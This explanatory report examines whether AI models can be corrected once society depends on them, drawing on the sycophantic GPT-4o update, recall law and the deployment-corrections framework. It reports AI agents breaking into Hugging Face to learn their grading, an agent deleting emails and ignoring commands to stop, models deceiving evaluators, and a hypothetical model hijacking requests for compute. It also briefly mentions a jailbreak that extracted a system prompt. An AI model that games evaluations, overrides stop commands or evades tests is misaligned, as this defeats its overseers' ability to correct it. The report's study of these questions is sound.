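# Whether AI that can no longer be withdrawn can still be corrected

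## What withdrawing, rolling back, patching and replacing a model mean

Large language models are AI programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write, answer questions, produce code and carry out tasks on a computer. Most people use them over the internet, sending requests to a model that runs on its developer's machines. As firms, public bodies and households arrange more of their work around these models, giving them up becomes harder. Whether it also becomes harder to correct them when something goes wrong depends a good deal on what the correction involves, as a small episode from 2025 begins to show.

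On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first post on the matter. Shutting down the service for all of them would have been a drastic response, and asking society to stop using AI altogether would not have been a solution.

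OpenAI had smaller steps available. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began moving traffic back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

### The terms

One word, "withdrawal", often covers several quite different acts, so it helps to fix some meanings at the start.

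- *Withdrawing AI as a whole* means ceasing to use AI systems of any kind across a sector or a society.
- *Model withdrawal* means taking one particular model out of service, whatever takes over its work.
- A *rollback* is a model withdrawal in which an earlier model takes over the work.
- *Replacement* means handing a model's work to a different model, from the same developer or another.
- A *patch* is a change to a model, or to the filters and instructions around it, that the developer makes while the model stays in service.
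- A *correction* is any step that ends or limits the harm from a fault. Patches, rules, replacement and withdrawal all count.
- A *fallback* is whatever does the work once a model is gone: an older model, a rival's model, other software or people.

On these definitions, OpenAI patched GPT-4o on Sunday and rolled it back on Monday, and both steps were corrections. The terms overlap, since every rollback is also a replacement by an older model. A replacement need not withdraw anything, because one customer can switch to a rival's model while others keep using the old one. The biggest difference on the list is between withdrawing AI as a whole and everything below it. A developer can take one model out of service while the use of AI across the economy keeps growing.

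### What each step does to the machines

A finished model is a large file of numbers, called weights, set during training. Engineers put the model into service by loading copies of the file into the memory of specialized chips in data centers, and routing software sends each request to one of the copies. Other software adds the system prompt, checks what users ask and what the model returns, and limits how much each user can do.

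The simplest way to withdraw a model is to set the routing software to stop sending it requests. The weights can stay on disk, so the developer can reverse the decision. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to incidents with AI models already in use, lists stronger measures under "shutdown": pulling the model from the market, cutting power to the part of the data center that hosts it, destroying it along with its data and systems, and barring its return until an independent review approves. Of these, only destruction is irreversible.

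A rollback also needs a set of older weights ready to load. Engineers start copies of the earlier model and shift requests to them. OpenAI said its rollback took 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The previous version had been in full use until a few days before, which presumably helped.

Replacing a model with another from the same developer works in much the same way. Switching to a rival's model shifts the work to the customer, who has to connect its software to a different company's service and retest any prompts and checks its staff wrote around the old model's behavior.

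Patches vary the most. Changing the system prompt means editing ordinary text, and the weights stay as they were. During the GPT-4o episode, a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its system prompt, then compared that prompt with the one in use after the rollback, Fortune (2025) reported. A filter is a separate program that blocks certain outputs, such as code that looks like malware or the genome sequence of a virus. Developers can also restrict how people use the model without changing it, by capping requests per hour or cutting off its access to outside tools. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that caps requests from everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services and energy firms. This limits the harm and spares the users who could least bear an interruption.

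Retraining is the slowest patch. According to OpenAI's description of its own method, developers start with a base model that has already learned from large amounts of text, then fine-tune it on example answers written by people or existing models. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind of answer more likely. To change a behavior, developers change the examples or the reward signals and repeat these stages. They then test the model with standard question sets, hands-on trials by staff and a trial release to a small number of users. The result is a new file of weights, which engineers load as they would any other model.

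Retraining can be hard to classify as a patch or a replacement. OpenAI released at least five major updates to GPT-4o under the same name, and each involved new training. It seems most useful to call retraining a patch when a developer adjusts an existing model to remove a fault, and to use "replacement" when a separately developed model takes over.

These measures assume that only the developer holds the weights. Some developers publish theirs, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. The developer then cannot reroute users to another model or impose a filter that they cannot delete. It can release a better version, but nobody has to install it, and the old copies go on working. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework because the restrictions they discuss would be "largely unenforceable" there. A leak has the same effect as publication.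 In another of their hypothetical cases, users of a leaked model work out ways past the filters on a second company's stronger model, and the second company withdraws its own model because the leaked one can no longer be withdrawn.

### Corrections and removals in medical-device law

Other fields have long separated repair from removal. US medical device rules do so explicitly in Title 21, Part 806 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *§ 806.2 Definitions*). A *correction* is the repair, modification, adjustment, relabeling, destruction or inspection of a device, including patient monitoring, without moving it from its point of use. A *removal* moves the device from its point of use to another location for the same purposes.

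*Infusion Pump Software Correction*, a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a correction made without withdrawing the product. It concerns the Ivenix pump, which feeds fluids and drugs into patients at a set rate. The software could overstate the remaining battery charge, so that a pump shut down without its usual alarms, and it could freeze if a nurse typed a rate with two leading zeros. The maker, Fresenius Kabi, had reported two serious injuries. The pumps stayed in the hospitals, and Fresenius Kabi sent new software to each one. Until it arrived, staff were to keep the pumps plugged in where possible and avoid typing the leading zeros.

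In a 2025 case, one notice contained both a removal and a correction, for two versions of a product with the same kind of fault. The product is a small braided tube that surgeons place in a brain artery to close off a bulge. Some tubes had reportedly failed to attach properly to the artery wall, with thirteen injuries and four deaths reported for the 027 version and four injuries and no deaths for the 021. According to FDA's *Embolization Device Recall and Correction*, the maker, Medtronic, told hospitals to stop using the 027 and return all unused stock, but only rewrote the instructions for the 021.

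Both notices carry the FDA's most serious rating. Even a device that could kill people may be repaired in place, because the choice between repairing and removing it depends on both how bad the danger is and whether a repair would be enough. Neither notice called for hospitals to give up infusion pumps or stop treating bulging arteries. Medtronic offered to help customers find replacement products.

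The FDA's terms need some care when applied to AI. Its "correction" is close to what this report calls a patch, and much narrower than correction as defined above. Its "removal" is close to model withdrawal, although nothing physically moves when a developer stops serving a model. The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* explains that "recall" covers both acts, although in ordinary speech the word suggests goods going back to the factory. "Market withdrawal" means fixing or removing a product over a minor violation or none, so it has little to do with withdrawing a dangerous model.

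### Why withdrawing AI as a whole is getting harder

In April 2023, the opinion piece *Large language models don't need a pause on research* (Sutcliffe, 2023) called for an immediate recall of every large language model until the companies could show that their products were safe. No government acted on it, but its reasoning about cost was plausible at the time. Sutcliffe described the recall as a "simple and cheap task" because it meant getting three companies to take down software that was not earning them any money.

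Withdrawing a widely used AI would now be difficult and expensive. ChatGPT grew from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in two months of 2026, by OpenAI's own count, according to *OpenAI*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's interview with the company's Adam Fry. More than 100 million customers were paying for it by December, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Among US businesses of all sizes, the share using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey period that ended on October 4, 2026, according to Census Bureau figures charted in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by the consultancy Kent Applied. The Bureau has reworded its question, so comparisons over time are a little uncertain.

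Many firms use AI, but the evidence that they rely on it heavily is much weaker. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives who responded spent an average of only 1.5 hours a week with it, and nine in ten reported that it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Many of those firms could probably stop using it now with little disruption. However, the same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and if they are even roughly right, firms will have more to lose by stopping each year.

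In this process, called *entrenchment*, a technology becomes harder to change or remove as people and institutions build around it. It can happen to a single model as well as to AI in general. O'Brien and colleagues expect customers, shareholders and possibly regulators to put more pressure on developers not to restrict a model as more users adopt it and put it to more sensitive uses.

### Misalignment, visible and hidden

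Many faults in AI systems are ordinary defects, like the one in the pump's battery gauge. The question is urgent because of another fault, *misalignment*, which means that a model pursues ends its developers and users did not intend. A model pursues an end in this sense if its behavior steers steadily toward some result, whether or not it has wishes or feelings.

The flattering GPT-4o is a mild example. That update added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The company wanted a helpful model but trained one that was more inclined to please. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model that "so clearly has different goals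 than they want for it".

Users noticed that misalignment within days, although the update had passed OpenAI's checks. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The checks did not catch the problem because none of those that governed releases measured flattery. OpenAI has since been adding such a measure.

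That remedy would not be available for *hidden misalignment*, where the fault escapes the tests because the model behaves well during testing. O'Brien and colleagues describe how a deceptive AI might realize it is being evaluated and "play along" until it can get past the checks. A new test does not help much if the model can recognize that one too. The developer may then have no particular reason to act until harm has occurred, and no good way to confirm afterwards that a patch has worked.

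Hidden misalignment also casts doubt on the fallback model. A *shared fault* is one present both in a model and in the models that could replace it. Successive versions are often trained from the same base model, so going back one version undoes the latest round of training but leaves any earlier faults in place. Shared faults need not be hidden. OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, and it described the version it restored only as having "more balanced responses". O'Brien and colleagues note that a company may have to pull earlier versions too when it is unclear whether reverting would solve anything.

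### The inference

If tests cannot be relied on to show a fault, then taking the system away looks like the one remedy that does not depend on finding it. Set beside the adoption figures, that thought leads quickly to a worrying argument. People usually state it with "withdraw" left loose, so that it may mean giving up AI as a whole or pulling a single model:

1. Withdrawing AI is getting harder, because more people and institutions depend on it.
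2. Correcting AI requires the ability to withdraw it.
3. Therefore, correcting AI is getting harder.

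## The view that a technology can be corrected without being withdrawn

People who think of AI roughly as they think of electricity reject that argument's second premise. No rich country could give up electricity now, yet electricians, inspectors and manufacturers correct electrical faults every day. Electricity also became safer as people used more of it, whereas it should have become more dangerous if dependence ruled out correction.

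Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave this view its best-known statement in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so takes neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. Their claim does not cover military AI, and although they imagine AI far more advanced than it was in 2025, they do not try to predict what would come after that.

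### Defenses outside the model

The argument starts with misuse. Suppose a criminal uses AI for phishing, sending fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over passwords. The criminal asks for several harmless-looking things, such as a summary of someone's public posts and a persuasive email. The model that writes the email has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the plan exists only in the criminal's software. Training the model to refuse such requests would block honest users or miss the criminal, and probably both.

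Narayanan and Kapoor place the main defenses "downstream" of the model, where an attack reaches its target. Against phishing, these are email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training. They work the same way whichever model wrote the message, or if a person did. Withdrawing the model would add little, because a criminal could switch to another one.

They apply the same reasoning to misalignment. Hardened infrastructure hinders a model pursuing unintended ends just as it hinders a human attacker. The organization using the AI can also add controls from older branches of engineering. It can limit a system's access to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop operations when some measure passes a set limit. Regulators introduced breakers of this kind on stock markets after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated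 trading is thought to have played a part. The organization can take most of these steps without the model developer's help.

A misaligned system might still do a lot of damage before anyone noticed, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations give a system important work only after it has performed reliably in unimportant work. A serious fault should therefore appear while the system can still be stopped with little disruption. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the result would be "immediate shutdown and redesign".

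The view therefore still depends partly on withdrawal, since shutting down the robot is a small, early withdrawal. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't require withdrawing AI as a whole, but it does require people to stop particular systems, and faults to show before much depends on those systems.

One of their own examples suggests that this does not always happen. The health-records company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis, so in testing the tool partly relied on doctors having already suspected the condition. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the case to explain why risky fields adopt AI slowly. But the tool did reach hospitals,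 with no deception involved. Its failures eventually came to light because researchers could compare its alerts with the patients who turned out to have sepsis.

### Resilience as a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor pair this view with a policy of resilience, a term they take from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who define it most simply as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A resilient system may change considerably under a shock, but it keeps its core functions. Marchant and Stevens contrast resilience with risk analysis and precaution, which try to establish the dangers before release, and with liability, which makes someone pay after harm occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the dangers of AI are too hard to establish in advance for risk analysis and precaution to work well. Resilience means preparing before any harm occurs, both to make damage from a shock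 less likely and to limit any damage that happens. The shocks they consider include the theft of a model's weights and a sudden jump in what attackers can do.

They sort the measures into four groups:

- *Protecting society in general.* This covers institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labor markets.
- *Building the capacity to respond.* Governments would fund research on risks, hire technical experts, require developers of high-stakes systems to be transparent, and cooperate internationally.
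- *Defenses that help however AI turns out.* Examples are early-warning systems, mandatory reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and incentives for defenders to use AI themselves.
- *Spreading AI and its oversight more widely.* This means promoting competition, including through openly released models, making AI widely available for defense, and having several regulators instead of one.

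Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies. The fourth is risky, and they admit that it might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Developers can't control a model once they publish it, but everyone else can fall back on it if a company has to withdraw its own. They accept this trade-off between two kinds of correction, giving up some control over each model in return for more alternatives to it, but advise governments to pursue the fourth group cautiously and be ready to change course.

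They accept the trade because they think relying on one model is risky. When many applications run on the same model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit all of them, much as worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They use this warning to argue against "nonproliferation", meaning policies that would confine powerful AI to a few companies. The warning applies equally well to correction, since a fault is hardest to remove when it is in a model that everything runs on.

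Competition may help less than Narayanan and Kapoor hope, though. They point out that AI researchers tend to herd around popular ideas, and models built on the same ideas could easily share faults. Customers can also get stuck with one supplier. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list a July 2026 essay by Narayanan and Akash Kapur, on the risk of businesses becoming locked in, among their most important.

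*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, restates the policy in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify stopping companies from selling some products. It compares such restrictions with the control of nuclear weapons, which was enormously expensive and enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and open models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Restrictions can therefore gain a few months, and the paper argues that governments should use that time to strengthen schools, hospitals, power grids and other poorly defended places. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, from the policy research institute RAND, makes a related argument that resilience should be a core element of national AI strategy.

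In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they call the US government's record on it "underwhelming". They see this as a reason to fix ordinary policymaking. Until someone does, the view describes how a society could correct AI without withdrawing it, but gives less assurance that the society will.

### Learning by releasing

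AI developers hold a version of this view. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model, an early text-writing system, for about nine months because it feared misuse. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company described that caution as suited to a world in which very powerful AI arrives in a single leap. It said it now expected continuous progress, in which case developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. It calls this practice *iterative deployment*, which means releasing models in steps, watching how they fail in use, fixing the failures, and giving society time to adapt.

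The flattering GPT-4o update is a clear example, because no test before release could have been as varied as what people do with a chatbot.

It was also an easy case because ordinary users could see the fault and a version without the worst of it was only days old. Developers learn from iterative deployment about faults that people notice and object to, but part of the trouble with GPT-4o was that its training rewarded answers people liked. OpenAI also earns money from its releases, so it has a financial reason to prefer learning this way.

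Events in the summer of 2026 exposed a different gap in this view, which is that AI can cause harm before it is released. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's *agents*, models set up to carry out tasks on computers by themselves, gained access to the internet during an evaluation. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. OpenAI had not released these agents to anyone, so they had not been given gradually more important work on which they could have failed first.

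Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and that they had been "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions. In their 2025 guide, they had written that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They still think methods already known in 2026 would have prevented the break-in, but they now say that control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in it. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how the companies govern themselves.

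### Electric wiring

Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity mainly to show how slowly a technology changes the economy. Factories saw little gain in productivity until nearly 40 years after the first central power station. Electricity's safety record matters more to the question of correction.

Thomas Edison opened an electric power station in New York in 1882. Early installers often strung wires with poor insulation and loose joints, which caused fires and fatal shocks. In 1889, after a lineman died on the overhead wires in front of a crowd, New York City sent crews to cut down dangerous lines. Part of the correction was therefore removal, but most of it came through standards. Insurers, who were paying for the fires, backed a testing laboratory in Chicago in 1894, and in 1897 a group of insurers, engineers and architects agreed on the first National Electrical Code.

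The code has legal force only where cities and states write it into law. Inspectors check new wiring against it, and laboratories test appliances and let manufacturers label the ones that pass. A committee revises the code every few years, so engineers can write a rule against a fault once they understand it.

Corrections to a technology already in use can take decades to spread. In 1961 Charles Dalziel, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, devised a switch that compares the current flowing out to an appliance with the current coming back. If some is missing, it may be passing through a person, and the switch cuts the power in a fraction of a second. The electrical code required such switches for bathroom outlets from 1975 and for kitchen counters from 1987. These rules covered new construction, so owners of older houses mostly didn't have to change their outlets until they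 renovated. By 2000, about four decades after Dalziel devised the switch, accidental deaths from electric current in the United States had fallen to about 400 a year, from more than 1,000 a year in the 1970s, while electricity use had roughly doubled. The switch was only one of the causes.

### Internet software

In their 2026 reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor use the internet as an example of a technology that was corrected without being withdrawn. When worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, rebuilt browsers and operating systems, automated their testing and got better at distributing patches. Nobody responded by restricting access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the transition was painful, and that for a while teenagers could knock major shopping sites offline.

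The Heartbleed bug is a good test of this view because it was in OpenSSL, a free software library that a large part of the internet uses to encrypt traffic. A version released in March 2012 let a visitor send a short message and ask for it back, but the server did not check the length the visitor claimed. Someone who sent one word and claimed it was 64 kilobytes long got back the word plus whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Researchers disclosed the bug on April 7, 2014, and OpenSSL's developers published a fix the same day.

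The largest sites installed the Heartbleed fix within a day or two. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), by Zakir Durumeric and colleagues, used repeated scans of the internet and found that about 3% of encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable two months later. Nobody could force owners to act, and in January 2017, almost three years after the fix, the search engine Shodan still counted roughly 200,000 vulnerable servers.

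Replacing a flawed protocol went faster where a few companies controlled one end of the connection. In October 2014, Google researchers showed that an attacker could force browsers back to SSL 3.0, an encryption protocol from 1996, and then read parts of the traffic. Its successor had been available since 1999. Browser makers disabled SSL 3.0 over the next few months, and sites that supported nothing newer lost most of their visitors until they upgraded.

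Patching has its own dangers. In October 2026 a leak revealed a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, a day before the fix was ready. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #191*, thought the leak had probably taken many small sites down permanently. Even a patch that works protects only the people who install it, and everyone else is more exposed than before until they do. Hosted AI models largely avoid this delay, but models with public weights are in the same position as the 200,000 servers.

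### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On October 29, 2018, a faulty reading set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

Regulators first tried to correct the plane in service. On November 7 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual telling pilots how to respond, while Boeing worked on new software. An internal FAA analysis from the time estimated that, without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The planes kept flying, and on March 10, 2019, the software brought down a second one in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next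 day and the FAA followed on March 13.

Boeing rewrote the software so that it compared two sensors, acted only once for each event and could not overpower the pilots. The FAA cleared the plane to fly again on November 18, 2020, after 20 months. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. While the plane was grounded, airlines canceled some flights and used older 737s and other aircraft for the rest.

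People sometimes cite the 737 MAX as proof that a technology can be corrected without being withdrawn, and it does show that about air travel. But the long grounding was what this report calls a model withdrawal, and it came after a patch had failed. If the FAA had been unable to ground one type of aircraft without stopping all flights, it would presumably have hesitated even longer.

### What made these corrections possible

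In all three cases people could check for the fault. Heartbleed went undiscovered for two years, but once it was found, anyone could send a server one message and see whether it leaked. An inspector can look at a wire, and investigators can read a flight recorder. It also matters that these checks give the same answer whoever runs them.

There was also a replacement without the fault in each case. Electricians had better insulation, OpenSSL's developers had a fixed version, and airlines had older planes that lacked the new software. A replacement doesn't help if it has the same fault. When Britain's air traffic control system failed in August 2023, the backup failed at the same moment because it ran the same logic on the same input, according to Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys, quoted in ITPro's *Third time lucky* (2026). That outage delayed 700,000 passengers. A different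 part of the system failed in September 2026, a few months after an official review of the earlier outage had closed all 34 of its recommendations.

Finally, someone could order the change. City inspectors could refuse to approve a building, and the FAA could ground a plane. The internet had the weakest authority of the three, and some of its machines went uncorrected the longest. But an authority does not guarantee speed. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks of the delay. They offer this as an example of institutions adopting new technology slowly, but it also shows that institutions are slow to give up old technology.

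### Leaded gasoline

Correction can take most of a century even when a better product exists. In December 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead in gasoline stopped engines from knocking, and leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after exposure to tetraethyl lead. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and the manufacturer suspended sales in 1925.

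Leaded gasoline was off the market in the United States for about a year. Withdrawing it then would have been cheap, and General Motors' own engineers knew that ethanol also prevented knocking. But the evidence concerned workers who handled the concentrated additive. In 1926 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for banning the diluted fuel, although it recommended further study, and sales resumed. Industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades. Meanwhile, oil companies built refineries and carmakers built engines around the additive. The British scholar David Collingridge later described this kind of entrenchment.

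In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. The United States began phasing down leaded gasoline in the 1970s. The catalytic converters in new cars, installed to remove other pollutants from exhaust, helped the phase-down because lead ruins them. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. The United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it in 2021.

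Better alternatives to leaded fuel existed the whole time, and governments had the power to ban it, but the harm was hard to see. Exhaust fumes put a little lead into everyone's body without causing a crash or fire to investigate, and the industry had a strong incentive to dispute the effects of such small doses.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this kind of problem when they compare transportation with social media. When a car fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the company suffers for it. Researchers still dispute how recommendation algorithms affect people, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media. Their view is much more convincing for the uses that resemble transportation. A chatbot that slightly worsens the judgment of hundreds of millions of people would be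 more like leaded gasoline than a 737 MAX, and it could do this without being dramatically misaligned.

### Faults that hide from the test

The main objection to the analogy is that electricity does not pursue aims or behave differently when an inspector is present. A badly insulated wire is badly insulated all the time, but a model's misalignment might be hidden. If it is, giving models gradually more important work would filter out clumsy systems and let deceptive ones through.

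Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, has argued that something like this is already happening. Prospect magazine discussed *AI as Normal Technology* alongside his remark to the New York Times that researchers were catching AI systems lying and were "pretty sure" the systems knew that what they said was false. AI systems also don't always stop when told to. A commentary in Fortune (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk and ignore her repeated commands to stop. Someone can also halt an agent by cutting off its access, which does not depend on its cooperation. But the incident shows that "immediate shutdown" requires an off switch that works from outside the system and someone monitoring it.

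Ordinary technology can also behave differently under test, so its contrast with AI is less sharp than the objection suggests. From about 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. Some 11 million cars had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and US regulators announced the violation in September 2015. But this took about six years, and engineers had written the trigger on purpose and could be made to explain it. In a language model, deception could emerge from training without anyone writing it, and then nobody would know what triggers it.

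Narayanan and Kapoor take the possibility seriously but reject the conclusion. In their view deception is "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", which developers should work on during development and for as long as the system is in use. They argue that evaluators already test powerful models for deception and that better AI also improves detection. Developers can also examine the inside of their own system, which investigators of human deceivers cannot do, though Narayanan and Kapoor note that the value of this advantage depends on how much researchers invest in *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside a model. Where detection fails, downstream defenses remain. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle whether it is.

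Kapoor and Narayanan now have some evidence for their view. In their 2026 essay, they point out that the agents in that summer's incidents were "incompetent at hiding their traces", and that the public learned of the behavior while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. They take this as support for their expectation that dangerous behavior will appear gradually and visibly. The incidents do fit their view, and a sudden catastrophe from a model that had passed every check would have been strong evidence against it.

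The incidents show only that clumsy misbehavior comes to light, though, because an agent that hid its traces well would not be in the record. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, many AI safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly as they improve. Calling deception an engineering problem is reasonable if engineers can tell when they have solved it, as the electricians and the OpenSSL developers could and Boeing eventually could. But a model that recognizes tests might produce the same results whether the repair worked or the model only got better at hiding the problem.

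Downstream defenses could limit the harm from a fault that nobody can find, and this is probably the most durable part of the view. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates cases where regaining control of an AI would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible, and argues that the impossible ones call for immediate investment in resilience, to restrict what an AI could attack. Such defenses would leave the fault in place and the model in use.

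## The view that taking a faulty model out of service is the backstop

Some people who worry about misalignment want more than defenses outside the model. They want a developer to be able to take a suspect model out of service quickly, as the backstop for when everything else fails. Their argument has four steps:

1. Misalignment belongs to a particular trained model. The ends a model pursues come out of its training, so a model with different training may not share them.
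2. Patches act on behavior that someone has noticed, so nobody can trust them against a fault that hides.
3. A model that isn't running can't do any harm, whatever ends it was pursuing.
4. The power to preserve is therefore model withdrawal. Losing the power to withdraw AI as a whole matters much less, because another model can take over the work.

Someone who accepts this view can agree that correcting AI sometimes requires withdrawal, but deny that correction gets harder as economies come to depend on AI. The grounding of the 737 MAX fits the view, since other planes kept flying.

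The claim that patches don't reliably remove faults rests on how patches work. A filter blocks outputs that someone thought to look for, and retraining needs examples of the behavior to discourage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback steers a model away from using a dangerous capability but doesn't directly remove it. If experiments showed that patches reliably remove faults, the case for withdrawal as a backstop would be much weaker.

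People can stop a faulty model without understanding what is wrong with it. But they do have to suspect that something is wrong, so withdrawal is a backstop only against faults that have shown up at least once.

### The deployment-corrections framework

O'Brien and colleagues borrowed the structure of their 2023 framework from cybersecurity, where companies plan in advance how to respond to a break-in. They sort the measures a developer can take into five kinds:

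- *Limits on users.* The developer bans particular people or groups, or keeps the model open only to approved ones.
- *Limits on frequency.* It caps the number of requests, users, or applications built on the model.
- *Limits on capabilities.* It shortens the text the model can take in at once, filters outputs, stops customers from fine-tuning the model, or prevents the model from setting itself new sub-goals.
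- *Limits on uses.* It forbids high-stakes applications, offers only narrow versions of the model, or cuts off its access to other software.
- *Shutdown.* It takes the model off the market, for a time or for good.

Developers can combine these measures. Most of them work best when the developer knows which users or outputs are causing trouble. Limits on sub-goals and outside software don't depend on this, because they reduce what a model can do whatever its goals are. Shutdown stops the model from doing anything.

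The work has four stages. In *preparation*, the developer works out which disasters its model could contribute to, decides what evidence would trigger a response, and writes down who may order each response. In *monitoring*, it keeps testing the released model, scans requests and outputs, collects reports from users, and separates real incidents from false alarms. In *execution*, which begins once staff confirm a serious incident, they alert government agencies and other companies, contain the harm, look for the cause, and move customers to fallbacks. In *follow-up*, the developer decides whether the model can return. O'Brien and colleagues want outside testers to take part in that decision and an extremely high bar for returning any model shown to be capable of causing a catastrophe.

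One of their hypothetical cases illustrates this with a misaligned model, Model D, which has internet access and has been in public use for a week. A user asks one copy of it to develop a universal antiviral drug. The copy determines that it needs more computing power, hacks into the channel that carries customers' requests to other copies, and swaps some of those requests for pieces of its own project. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of requests get answers unrelated to what the customers asked. Over the next hour the share rises to about 30%.

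The developer has set Model D to go offline automatically for everyone except a small group of essential users if more than 3% of answers are marked unsatisfactory. After this happens, security staff notice that the strange answers all concern biology, check with a few customers, and by five o'clock conclude that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down without asking them. Tests later show that the model itself was responsible. The company then decides not to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model could do the same.

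The 3% limit is less sensitive than it looks, because in this case people see only about one in ten of the wrong answers and other software uses the rest. When 15% of answers are wrong, complaints can reach only 1.5%, and they reach 3% only when about 30% are wrong. If the model had hijacked a steady 10% of requests, it would never have tripped the limit, although large customers might have complained directly, as some do in the story. A lower limit would catch more faults but also cause more false alarms, which cut off customers needlessly and teach staff to ignore warnings.

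The developer also has to keep control of any copies it shares. If a business partner holds the weights, O'Brien and colleagues want the developer to require that partner to comply with decisions to restrict or pull the model.

O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance. Contracts would require these plans and protect the developer when it has to carry them out. They concede that fallbacks don't suit some tasks, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, where it may be safer to limit the role of AI from the start.

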